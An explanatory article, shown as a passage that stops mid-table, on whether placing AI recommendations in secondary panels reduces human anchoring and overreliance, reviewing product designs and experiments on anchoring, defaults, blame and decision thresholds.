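# Placing AI Recommendations in Secondary Panels

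## What does it mean to put an AI recommendation in a secondary panel?

Staff in many organisations use software in which an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the decision. The recommendation may be a price, a diagnosis, a category for a customer's complaint or a verdict on whether a security alarm is genuine. Placing it in a secondary panel means moving it out of the primary workflow (the screens and steps a person must go through to record a decision) and into a sidebar, a collapsed section or a separate view that the person can choose to consult. Designers who favour this want the person to form a judgement first and treat the AI's answer as one more piece of information, though the obvious worry is that some people will never look at it.

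In a hypothetical city housing office, a worker decides how much emergency rent support each applicant gets. She opens a file and finds a letter from the tenant, two bank statements and a note from the landlord. The "amount granted" field below them is already filled in with 600, and a small icon marks the number as the AI's. She can change it, but if she just presses save, the tenant gets 600.

In the secondary-panel version of the screen, the letter, the statements and the note are where they were, but the field is empty and she cannot save until she types something. At the right edge is a closed strip labeled "AI suggestion". If she clicks it, it opens and shows 600. She can also type 750, save, and go on to the next file without seeing what the model recommended.

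### Yocco's statement of the design

The redrawn screen follows advice from Victor Yocco (2026) in *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions*, his July column for the design magazine UXmatters. Yocco is a user-experience researcher at the workplace software company ServiceNow. He recommends moving the AI's answer into a secondary panel or expandable section, where he argues it is just available information. In the primary workflow, he says, it becomes the starting point for the person's own thinking. Psychologists call this anchoring, when a value seen beforehand pulls a later judgement towards it.

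The panel is one of four patterns he offers against anchoring. Before using any of them, he says, a team should ask whether the person's judgement ought to be independent of the AI at this point in the work. If not, he thinks showing the recommendation first is reasonable and most efficient. He further limits the panel to work led by experts, who know enough to form their own view and whose view is part of what makes the oversight worth having. He thinks newcomers to a field may do better with the recommendation in plain sight, so they can learn from it.

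He expects the panel to work because "the physical separation creates psychological separation," but he cites no study for this. His column lists two references, Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper on judgement under uncertainty and a 2006 paper by Epley and Gilovich on why people adjust too little from a starting value. Both papers concern anchoring in general and do not test a panel.

The sentence can also be read in two ways. Distance itself might weaken a recommendation's influence, so that a number at the edge of the screen affects people less than the same number in the middle, even when both are in view. Or distance might matter only because it leads people to look at the number later, or not at all. Yocco's own argument favours the second reading. He warns that training people to think independently will not overcome anchoring while the recommendation is visible during the decision,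 as it is in an open sidebar. By that reasoning, an open sidebar should do little to reduce anchoring, and a closed one should do more. But his wording, "secondary panel or expandable section", covers both open and closed panels.

### Position, visibility and timing

The word "panel" conflates three properties of a recommendation. Position is where on the screen the recommendation appears. Visibility is whether the person can see it without an action such as clicking or hovering. Timing is whether the person can see it before forming a judgement.

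The two housing-office screens differ in the recommendation's position and visibility, and probably in its timing. They also differ in the default, because the prefilled 600 takes effect if the worker does nothing, and people tend to keep defaults (the default effect). If awards shifted after the redesign, nobody could tell which of these changes was responsible.

Smaller redesigns would separate them. Suppose the office empties the field and shows the 600 in an open sidebar. The number has moved and is no longer the default, but the worker still sees it as soon as she opens the file. This is always-shown advice, which many studies call concurrent advice. Suppose the office then closes the sidebar. The 600 becomes on-demand advice, which she sees only if she asks, but she can still ask before she has read the tenant's letter. To control the timing, the office would need a human-first order,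 in which the software withholds the recommendation until she has recorded an answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a paper on AI decision support, classes both on-demand advice and human-first order as cognitive forcing, meaning design features that make a person think at the moment of decision. The grouping is fair, but only human-first order requires the person to answer before seeing the recommendation.

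The common variants sort like this:

| Variant | Position | Can the person see it without acting? | Can the person see it before judging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled field | In the decision field | Yes | Yes |
| Inline suggestion | Where the person is typing | Yes | Yes |
| Pop-up | On top of the work | Yes | Yes, if it opens with the case |
| Open sidebar | Beside the work | Yes | Yes |
| Icon with hover text | Beside a field or in the margin | Only the icon | Only by hovering early |
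| Collapsed section | Beside or below the work | Only the heading | Only by opening it early |
| Button on request | Anywhere | Only the button | Only by asking early |

An open sidebar has the same answers in the last two columns as a prefilled field, but it differs in position and its value does not take effect by itself. Many pop-ups differ from both because they are interruptive alerts, which the person must answer or dismiss before work can continue. An open sidebar is a non-interruptive display, so it requires no response.

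The icon is an awkward case because it can itself carry information. Microsoft's *Better Control over Your Copilot Code Suggestions* (2025) describes several of these variants in one product, the code editor Visual Studio, where the AI assistant Copilot proposes code. By default, Copilot's completions appear inline as the programmer types. One setting makes them appear only after a keyboard shortcut. Another hides "next edit suggestions", which are predictions of what the programmer will change next, behind an indicator in the margin that opens with a click or the Tab key. The software still generates these suggestions in the background, and the indicator points to the relevant line, so a programmer who never opens a suggestion still learns that it exists and where it is.

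Showing an icon only when the model has a suggestion hardly matters for code, but in a decision tool it could give the answer away. If software for insurance claims showed an icon only when the model rated a claim as suspicious, the icon would reveal that rating, and collapsing the text behind it would hide very little.

### What existing products do

Makers' documentation shows that the terms "side panel" and "secondary" are only loosely related. This documentation is evidence of what the screens contain, but not of how they affect people's judgement.

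Microsoft Defender is a tool for teams that respond to cyberattacks. According to Microsoft, when an analyst opens the page for an incident, Copilot automatically generates recommendations, which appear on cards in a pane on the right. One kind of card recommends whether to classify the incident as a true positive, a false positive or informational. The pane is secondary only in its position, because the analyst sees the AI's classification without clicking, and classifying the incident is a large part of what the analyst is there to decide.

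ServiceNow divides things differently, with predicted case categories in the primary workflow and other suggestions in a side panel. ServiceNow's *Record categorization* (2026) describes software that reads a customer's message, predicts the category of the case and fills in the field. An icon marks the predicted value, and a banner at the top of the record announces that there are predictions. The field's menu lists three recommended values first, and they stay there for the life of the case whatever the agent picks. According to ServiceNow's *CSM Configurable Workspace contextual side panel components* (2026), the same product's side panel contains case details, attachments and message templates, along with two tabs, Recommended Actions and Agent Assist, that suggest help articles and possible solutions.

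Salesforce lets customers choose how much its Einstein software automates within a form. It can list three values for the agent to pick from, select the best one for the agent to confirm, or save a value without the agent. The more automated options call for higher confidence in the prediction. The options differ in how much the agent has to do to accept a recommendation, but all three keep it in the form instead of moving it to a secondary panel.

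Makers who do use the side of the screen often have reasons unrelated to independent judgement, so an AI sidebar is not necessarily evidence of support for Yocco's theory. SAP, another maker of business software, tells designers in its guidelines that the placement of a conversational AI depends largely on what it will generate, including how complex and how long the content is. A post on ServiceNow's community site explains how to make the side panel start collapsed for all users, because some customers dislike how much room it takes up. That setting also turns always-shown advice into on-demand advice. GitLab's *Design Direction & Paradigm*, a design note for a software-development platform, comes closer to Yocco's thinking. It describes a panel that gives help "when requested, not when the system thinks it's needed", though the stated aim is to avoid interrupting people.

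The clearest counterexample to judging a panel by its position is one that people have to work through. Komodo Health's *AIMI Recommends* describes software for specialists who handle medical enquiries. An AI agent reviews each enquiry and proposes records to create, such as a report that a patient suffered an adverse event. The proposals appear in a panel in the console's utility bar, at the edge of the main record. The panel opens automatically while any recommendation awaits review and minimises once the specialist has dealt with them all. Each proposed record has a card where the specialist must either accept the record, which creates it, or reject it and give a reason. Neither decision can be undone from the card.

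This is a side panel, but it belongs to the primary workflow because the specialist's job is to approve or refuse what is in it. Some proposals may not get a specialist's response, since each organisation's rules determine which decision points need a specialist, and the software locks any waiting cards if someone closes an enquiry early. Still, the panel's purpose is to make sure a person responds to the AI's proposals, which is close to the opposite of letting that person decide without them.

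### What researchers count

Researchers classify these designs mainly by who acts when. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez et al., 2025) reviewed 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions and found 131 distinct sequences of interaction. In 67 of them, the recommendation appeared together with the case. In 28, the person answered first, and in 25, the person had to ask for something from the AI. Fourteen sequences involved a request for the AI's actual answer, but the person could skip the request and decide alone in only three of those. Those three are the closest in the review to the housing worker's closed strip.

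These numbers concern timing and visibility. None of the review's seven patterns is about position, so a study with an open sidebar and a study with the advice printed under the question would fall in the same group. One pattern is called "secondary assistance", but the term refers to information that bears on the decision without answering it, such as a risk category that a clinician still has to interpret. ServiceNow's help articles would count, but the 600 in the closed strip would not, because it answers the worker's question directly.

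This research often measures overreliance, underreliance and the consultation rate. Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation. In the housing office, suppose the AI recommends 600, but the right award is 900 because the landlord's note mentions a debt that the model missed. If the worker grants 600 because the AI recommended it, she is overrelying on it. Underreliance is rejecting a correct recommendation or never consulting it. An example is granting 450 when the recommended 600 is right. The consultation rate is the share of cases in which the person opens or reads the recommendation. If the worker opens the strip in 30 of 200 files, the rate is 15 percent.

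A low consultation rate changes what underreliance means, because workers who don't follow the advice may never have seen it. A saved award of 450 could come from a worker who read the recommended 600 and overruled it, perhaps after weighing it badly, or from one who never opened the strip. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. It counts deliberately ignoring an AI's output as an interaction, because the person has at least perceived it, but ordinarily counts no interaction if nobody encounters the output.

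Consultation is easy to record when the panel is closed, because the user has to click to open it, though a click does not prove that anyone read the contents. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022) used this kind of count to group volunteers by how many of ten posts they had consulted the AI on. An open sidebar requires no click that could be recorded, and a prefilled field provides even less evidence of consultation. ServiceNow scores an autofilled value as correct if it matches the final value in the record, so the score is the same whether an agent checked the category and agreed with it or never looked.

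## Why does a recommendation shown first become the starting point?

A housing worker who saves the prefilled 600 may have done so for several reasons. Seeing the number may have moved her own estimate closer to it. She may have kept it because it was already in the field. She may have thought 750 was fairer but not wanted to answer for overruling the software. When the question is yes or no, such as whether a bank statement is forged, she may need less evidence than usual to say yes because the AI recommended that answer. She may also have learned something from the recommendation, since the model can detect patterns that she can't, in which case she was right to follow it.

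A secondary panel should weaken some of these influences and leave others unchanged. The experiments on these influences mostly compare a recommendation with no recommendation, or an early number with a late one, so they test the effects of visibility and timing. None of the experiments moved a recommendation from one part of a screen to another.

### Anchoring

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Each participant said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated it. The median estimate was 25 among people who got a 10 and 45 among people who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the number's effect on their estimates.

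The wheel is a useful test because its number carries no information, so any movement towards it is a mistake. An AI recommendation usually carries some information, and a person may be right to move towards it. The participants also had to compare the wheel's number with the true value before they answered, a step most software doesn't require.

People can supply their own anchors too. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. So if the AI's 600 were hidden, the housing worker would still have a starting point, perhaps the monthly rent or what she gave the last tenant. Yocco accepts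 this, and argues for asking people to answer first because their own number will compete with the AI's.

### Two explanations of anchoring

One explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. They move away from it in steps and stop at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose the housing worker finds anything between 700 and 900 plausible. She will stop near 700 if she starts from 600, and near 900 if she starts from 1,000. Yocco takes this explanation from Epley and Gilovich's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006).

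But Epley and Gilovich's earlier papers suggest that this doesn't fit AI advice well. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants who thought aloud mentioned adjusting only from anchors they had come up with themselves. Someone asked at what temperature vodka freezes might think of 0°C, know that it is too warm, and work downwards. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) reports that people adjust from anchors like this, which they know are close but wrong, and not from uncertain values that someone else provides. The worker in the housing office didn't come up with the 600 and doesn't know whether it is wrong.

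The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler offered a different explanation, called selective accessibility, that suits outside numbers better. When the worker asks herself whether 600 could be right, she looks for reasons it might be. She notices that the arrears in the landlord's letter come to 580, and pays less attention to the line about a second debt. When she settles on an amount, the facts that fit 600 come to mind most easily.

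These explanations imply different times to open a panel. If the worker looks for facts that confirm the recommendation, she should read the file before she sees the 600, even if she hasn't settled on a number. If she adjusts too little from the recommendation, reading first helps only if it gives her a number of her own to start from.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment with 312 people recruited on the online platform Prolific. Some saw an anchor before the information they needed for an estimate, and others saw it afterwards. The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower score means a stronger pull towards the anchor. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came after the information. This result supports reading the file before seeing the recommendation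 and fits selective search well, although some participants may have formed a rough estimate while they read.

The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The paper reports a standardised effect size of 0.52, but its own averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79. The researchers' preregistered plan is available only on request.

Later research has made the distinction between the two explanations less clear. Simmons and colleagues (2010) found that people do adjust from numbers that others give them, but that the adjustment is hard to detect when people don't know whether to go up or down. They concluded that the two theories are complementary. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds that people may avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. In one of its studies, participants adjusted less after considering whether the answer lay within a small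 distance of the anchor. By that account, 750 might feel extreme to someone who was shown 600, though it wouldn't to someone who started with an empty field.

Some research casts doubt on the adjustment theory. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move in one direction away from an anchor, as the theory requires. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists two attempts to repeat Epley and Gilovich's 2006 work. One failed, as warning people about anchoring did not change how far they adjusted from their own anchors. The other had mixed results. It again found robust anchoring, but neither a warning nor a heavier mental load affected it.

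The evidence that anchoring happens is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. Yocco's claim that training won't eliminate anchoring has held up fairly well, but his explanation of why it happens seems less well supported.

### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. After a two-week gap, they estimated the same 20 again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

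The researchers then modeled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the person's earlier estimate and the AI's. Overall, the fitted weights were 0.55 for the person's estimate and 0.44 for the AI's.

| Condition | Weight on own earlier estimate | Weight on AI's estimate | Reliance score (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

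The reliance score, which measures how far each person moved towards the AI, showed a statistically significant difference between the two conditions (p = 0.017). The researchers did not directly test whether the AI's weight differed between them.

It is less clear how much of this is anchoring in the wheel-of-fortune sense, because, as Rosbach and colleagues note, giving about half the weight to good independent advice is generally rational. The AI also reduced the participants' mean error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

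Another problem with the weights is that nobody did the second round without the AI. People may well estimate more accurately on a second look, and the AI's number also tends to be near the truth, so some second estimates would have moved towards it even if participants had never seen it. The 0.44 therefore probably overstates the AI's pull. The comparison between hurried and unhurried images is less affected, because neither half included a second round without the AI.

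The harm is clearer at a cut-off. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25 percent tumour cells, so in practice it often matters most whether an estimate falls above or below that line. Participants switched sides to match the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. The AI therefore caused more bad reversals than good ones, even though it reduced the average error. Bad reversals were equally common with and without the countdown (19 each), but their mean error was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without.

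The AI's stronger influence under time pressure is what one would expect if moving away from an anchor takes effort, but other evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased anchoring on AI predictions of students' performance, and another in which it made no difference to shoppers' price judgements. Their countdown also imperfectly reproduces the pressure in a laboratory, which comes from the backlog of cases.

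### Default effects

A prefilled field also adds the default effect, which played no part in the wheel experiment. Yocco observes that prefilling a price changes the user's task from working out the right price to deciding whether the one on the screen is close enough.

People keep preset options for at least three reasons. Changing one takes effort, even if only a few keystrokes. A preset can look like an endorsement, so the housing worker may assume that her managers regard 600 as the normal award. A preset can also become a reference point. If the field already shows 600, awarding 450 feels like taking 150 away from the tenant, which it would not if the field had been empty.

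Leaving the field empty removes the difference in effort, since the worker must type a number whatever she decides. It does less to reduce the implied endorsement if the recommended 600 appears in an open sidebar under the office's logo, and the number can still serve as a reference point once she has seen it. Adding a "use this amount" button to the sidebar brings back the difference in effort, because she can accept with one click but must type to disagree.

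### The cost of overruling

People may follow a recommendation that they don't believe. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this mathematically, and its main example is a judge deciding whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. In the model, a recommendation can change both what the judge believes and what she stands to lose.

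The judge chooses an action A, which is either safe (jail) or risky (release). The outcome Y is good if the defendant would turn up to court and commit no crime, and bad otherwise. Jailing someone whose outcome would have been good costs $c_I$. Releasing someone whose outcome is bad costs $c_{II}$. If the judge thinks the probability of a bad outcome is p, releasing has an expected cost of $p\,c_{II}$ and jailing has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_I$. She should release whenever p is no higher than the point at which these are equal:

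$$p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}$$

Now add software that gives a recommendation R, either safe or risky. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a mistake hurts the judge more if she made it against the recommendation. Releasing against a "safe" recommendation costs her an extra $\Delta_{II}$ if the outcome is bad. Jailing against a "risky" recommendation costs her an extra $\Delta_I$ if the outcome would have been good. So her threshold now depends on what the software recommended:

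$$p^{safe} = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}} \qquad p^{risky} = \frac{c_I + \Delta_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_I}$$

To illustrate how this can change a decision with made-up numbers, let $c_I$ be 1 and $c_{II}$ be 3, so that a bad release is three times as costly as a needless jailing. The threshold $p^*$ is then 0.25. After the hearing, the judge puts the risk at 0.15. The software recommends jail, and she raises her estimate to 0.20. That is still below 0.25, so she should release. The expected cost is 0.20 × 3 = 0.60 for releasing and 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 for jailing.

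But suppose she also expects a public row if she overrules the software and the defendant commits a crime, which adds a cost of $\Delta_{II} = 4$. A bad release now costs her 7, so releasing has an expected cost of 1.40. Her threshold drops to 0.125, and she jails the defendant. She changed her decision because she feared overruling the recommendation, since the information in it wasn't enough to change her mind.

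McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the extra costs grow, people follow recommendations at least as often, and their decisions never improve and can get worse. In some settings, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. This can't happen when their model leaves out the extra costs, because a judge who understands the recommendation uses the information it contains.

Institutions can make it riskier to go against a recommendation. A doctor whose patient is harmed may have to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and a manager can more easily defend a bad hire if the software also recommended the candidate. The risk is often greater for one kind of mistake than for its opposite. Few people will challenge a doctor who orders an unnecessary test, and if a judge jails someone harmless, nobody sees what that person would have done if released.

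They can also come from psychology, through the same reference-point effect that makes people keep defaults. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a person compares her result with what she would have got by following the recommendation, and weighs losses from that point λ times as heavily as gains. This gives the same choices as their main model with $\Delta_I = (\lambda - 1)c_I$ and $\Delta_{II} = (\lambda - 1)c_{II}$. If λ is 2, the judge in the example has a threshold of 1/7 (about 0.14) when the software recommends jail, even if nobody will review her decision.

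They also consider a flat penalty for any departure from the recommendation, whether or not the departure is a mistake. This version fits a prefilled field better, since typing over the 600 takes the same keystrokes whether 750 is right or wrong. A flat penalty can lead someone to accept a value even when she is certain it is wrong.

The model is theoretical, so it can't show how large these costs are in a real court or hospital. McLaughlin and Spiess point to a 2023 study by Alex Albright, who isolated the causal effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that they changed how judges weighed risks. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the software give no recommendation in cases where its prediction is uncertain. In those cases a judge can't get into trouble for overruling it, as she still could if the recommendation were in a closed panel.

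### A shifted evidence threshold

For yes-or-no questions, researchers can separate how well a person tells the cases apart from how readily she says yes. The tool for this is signal detection theory. Suppose the housing worker checks bank statements for forgeries. Her hit rate H is the share of forged statements that she flags, and her false-alarm rate F is the share of genuine ones that she flags. The theory defines two measures:

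$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad c = -0.5\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Z(0.50) is 0, and Z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is higher when she separates forged statements from genuine ones better. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence she needs before she calls a statement forged. When c is zero, she misses forgeries at the same rate as she flags genuine statements. She needs less evidence when c is negative and more when it is positive.

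Imagine that she works without the AI for a month and then with it for a month:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Z(H) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| Z(F) | −0.84 | −0.41 |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Threshold c | 0.00 | −0.43 |

Her sensitivity has barely changed. With 100 forged and 100 genuine statements, she would judge 160 correctly without the AI and 156 with it, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would see little difference. But with the AI she wrongly accuses 34 honest tenants instead of 20, and misses 10 forgeries instead of 20.

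In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for a shift like this in an online experiment. They analysed results from 290 people in the UK. Each person saw sets of 16 words, many chosen to mislead, and judged whether a given theme was present. They did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without. The researchers selected the AI's answers from GPT-4 output so that 70 percent were right.

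The experiment randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group had no AI. Three got a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. The experiment tested whether the presence of a recommendation matters. It didn't test a secondary panel, so its results don't show where to put a recommendation.

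All three groups with a recommendation had lower thresholds (c) than the group without AI, by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, 0.34 with an explanation added and 0.21 with the exploration tools added. The group that explored evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the group without AI. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People with only a recommendation were the fastest, at 28.9 seconds per decision on average, and people exploring evidence without one were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds.

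Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but whether it did any harm is debatable. The starting threshold in their analysis was 1.16, which is very strict, so even after the largest drop, people demanded more evidence than a neutral judge would. Whether a move towards neutral is good depends on the consequences of the mistakes, so it would be more welcome if people were missing tumours than if they were accusing tenants of fraud. Benk and Miller also calculated the threshold across all cases together, so the result can't show whether a "yes" from the AI lowered it more than a "no" raised it.

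The shift also grew with use. Between practice and test, people shown a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds further, while the groups shown no recommendation did not.

Knowing more about the task did not seem to protect participants from the recommendation's influence. Those who knew more had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to their threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, which goes too far for a study of lay people doing word puzzles. The result also concerns where knowledgeable people set their threshold overall, not whether a recommendation moved them less than it moved others.

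Rosbach and colleagues did study professionals, and found that those with more experience relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up through four bands of experience. More experienced people may just ignore more advice, including good advice. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that experts and novices respond in the same way, which matters because Yocco recommends the panel for experts in particular.

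### What a panel should change

These mechanisms lead to fairly specific predictions for the housing office when the amount field is empty. The predictions differ depending on whether the 600 is in an open sidebar or behind a closed strip.

| Mechanism | Open sidebar | Closed strip, opened only after she has formed a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Little change, since she still sees 600 first | Weaker, since she has her own number |
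| Default effect | No preset value, though 600 can still act as a reference point | No preset value, and no reference point until she opens the strip |
| Cost of overruling | Unchanged | Unchanged if the office keeps a record of the recommendation |
| Evidence threshold (for yes-or-no questions) | Probably still lower | Close to unaided until she opens the strip |

The predictions in the right-hand column hold only if she reads the file before opening the strip. If she opens the strip first, the predictions for anchoring and the threshold are the same as for an open sidebar. An empty field removes the default no matter when she looks, so that prediction is the safest of the four.

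The threshold prediction is the least certain, because Benk and Miller's participants kept adapting. Someone who has spent months checking statements with a recommendation in view may have got used to saying yes on weak evidence, and could keep doing so in cases where she leaves the strip closed. An office could test this by comparing her false-alarm rate on those cases with that of colleagues who have never used the AI.

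Blame is a separate problem because it doesn't depend on what she sees. If the software stores the recommended 600 whether or not she opens the strip, an auditor can later ask why she granted 900, so she has good reason to open it every time and stay close to whatever it shows. Moving the panel wouldn't change that, but the office could change its audit rules to judge her on the reasons she recorded instead of on how far her amount is from the recommendation.

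## Does moving the recommendation aside weaken its influence?

A fairly simple experiment would test Yocco's claim that physical separation creates psychological separation. Every housing worker would get the same files and an empty amount field. Half of them, chosen at random, would see the recommended 600 right beside the field, and the other half would see it in an open sidebar. If awards in the sidebar group end up further from 600, position matters by itself.

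No published experiment appears to have tested whether moving an AI's recommendation aside weakens its influence. No eye-tracking study appears to have moved a recommendation around the screen and recorded how much people looked at it, either. Research on screen layout is scattered across many fields, so an exception may well exist. The closest studies kept the advice in one place, and most of the evidence on moving advice aside is actually about hiding it.

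Although its title mentions placement, *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested timing, by varying whether people read an AI summary before or after customer reviews. Its 278 participants judged four products sold on Amazon. They read the product description, then either the summary or four reviews, then the other, and rated the product after each step. In the fitted model, a summary moved people's attitude in its own direction by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and about 0.39 when it came after. The reviews had a similar influence in either order.

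This is mildly good news for a panel that people open late. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because people who have already read a few reviews learn less from a summary of them. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. So asking staff whether a sidebar affects them is probably a poor way to measure its influence.

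### Labels in the corner of the screen

At many airports, software compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph while an officer watches the results on a screen. To catch the software's mistakes, the officer must judge the faces for herself while the software's verdict is on the screen. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested whether people can do this.

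Thirty undergraduates looked at 210 pairs of photographs and decided whether each pair showed one person or two. A coloured label in the bottom right corner read "same", "different" or "unresolved". Fysh and Bindemann assigned the labels themselves rather than using real software, so that 60 percent were right, 20 percent were wrong and 20 percent were unresolved. They warned the students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore all the labels. They told a second group of 30, who saw the same material, to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong.

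| Instruction | Photographs show | Correct with right label | Correct with "unresolved" | Correct with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | One person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Two people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair | One person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Two people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students who tried to ignore the labels were still influenced by them. Over both kinds of pair, they were significantly more accurate when the label was right than when it was wrong. This gap was about twice as large among the students who checked. On wrongly labelled pairs alone, however, the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.05, against a threshold of 0.017 set to account for the number of comparisons). The figures for pairs showing two different people are also less reliable than the others, since each student saw only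 three such pairs with a wrong label.

Fysh and Bindemann then gave a third group reason to trust the labels. These students got feedback on their answers in the first of three blocks and saw no wrong labels until the last. In that last block, they were less accurate with a wrong label than with a right one, by 25 points when the photographs showed one person and by 39 points when they showed two. So a label in the corner can still strongly influence people who have learned to rely on it. Staff who have used a good model for a year are probably more like this group than like the first.

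An open sidebar, like the label, is away from the centre of the task and visible from the start. If people can't ignore a label when told to, it seems unlikely that they will ignore a recommendation just because it is in a sidebar. But the experiment can't show whether putting the label in the corner weakened its influence, because no group saw it anywhere else. The label was also hard to miss, since it was green, red or yellow and about half the area of the smaller photograph. A line of small grey text might have had less effect.

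According to *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (2026), which concerns an Italian face-recognition system, police officers are also sometimes ordered to disregard the similarity percentages on their screens. Fysh and Bindemann's results suggest that such an order won't be enough while the percentages remain visible. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) used a layout much like an open sidebar, with a randomly assigned score in a text field to the left of the faces. But both of its simulated programs had the field on the left, so the study can't isolate the effect of position either.

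### Quiet advice inside the workflow

AI advice can be made less prominent without being moved aside, and the best-known attempt to do so put it in the middle of people's work. Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019), in *Unremarkable AI*, noted that almost all decision support tools for clinicians had failed in practice, which earlier researchers blamed on a poor fit with how clinicians work. They built a tool that automatically makes the slides for clinicians' decision meetings and subtly includes a machine's prognosis in them. Their field evaluation suggested that clinicians would be more likely to encounter and accept a tool like this.

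A prognosis on a slide may be displayed unobtrusively, but everyone in the meeting has the slide in front of them. A secondary panel can show a recommendation in large, clear type, but nobody has to open it. Yang and colleagues wanted more clinicians to see the prognosis, whereas Yocco wants people to form a view before they see the AI's recommendation. Yang and colleagues evaluated whether clinicians would accept the tool, so their study gives no estimate of how much an unobtrusive prognosis sways a decision compared with a conspicuous one.

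If designers try to follow Yocco by making an open sidebar small and grey, they may get an effect he doesn't intend, because people who can still see the sidebar may absorb the recommendation without giving it much thought.

### Advice behind a button

The evidence on visibility is better, because several experiments have hidden the advice until people asked for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is an early and influential example. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something that tasted similar but contained much less. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would identify the carbohydrate source about one time in ten and get both choices right about one time in a hundred.

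The simulated AI correctly identified the main carbohydrate source 75 percent of the time. Otherwise, it failed to recognise that source in the photograph and recommended replacing the ingredient with the second most carbohydrate. It also listed four replacements, showing how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste.

Two of the designs were always-shown advice, one of them with a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three others were what Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing:

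- On demand: the advice stayed hidden unless the person clicked a button labelled "See AI's suggestion".
- Update: the person answered alone, then saw the advice and could change the answer.
- Wait: a message claimed for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice appeared.

Only the on-demand design is like a closed panel. In the update design, people answer before they see the advice, and the wait design eventually shows everyone the advice. Some participants also worked without any AI. Each person used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of each 12. The analysis covers 199 people. It excludes 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had used only designs that the paper leaves out.

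| Measure | No AI | Always-shown advice | Three forcing designs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong source | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Whole replacement right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole replacement right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Chose the AI's wrong replacement | n/a | 30% | 26% |

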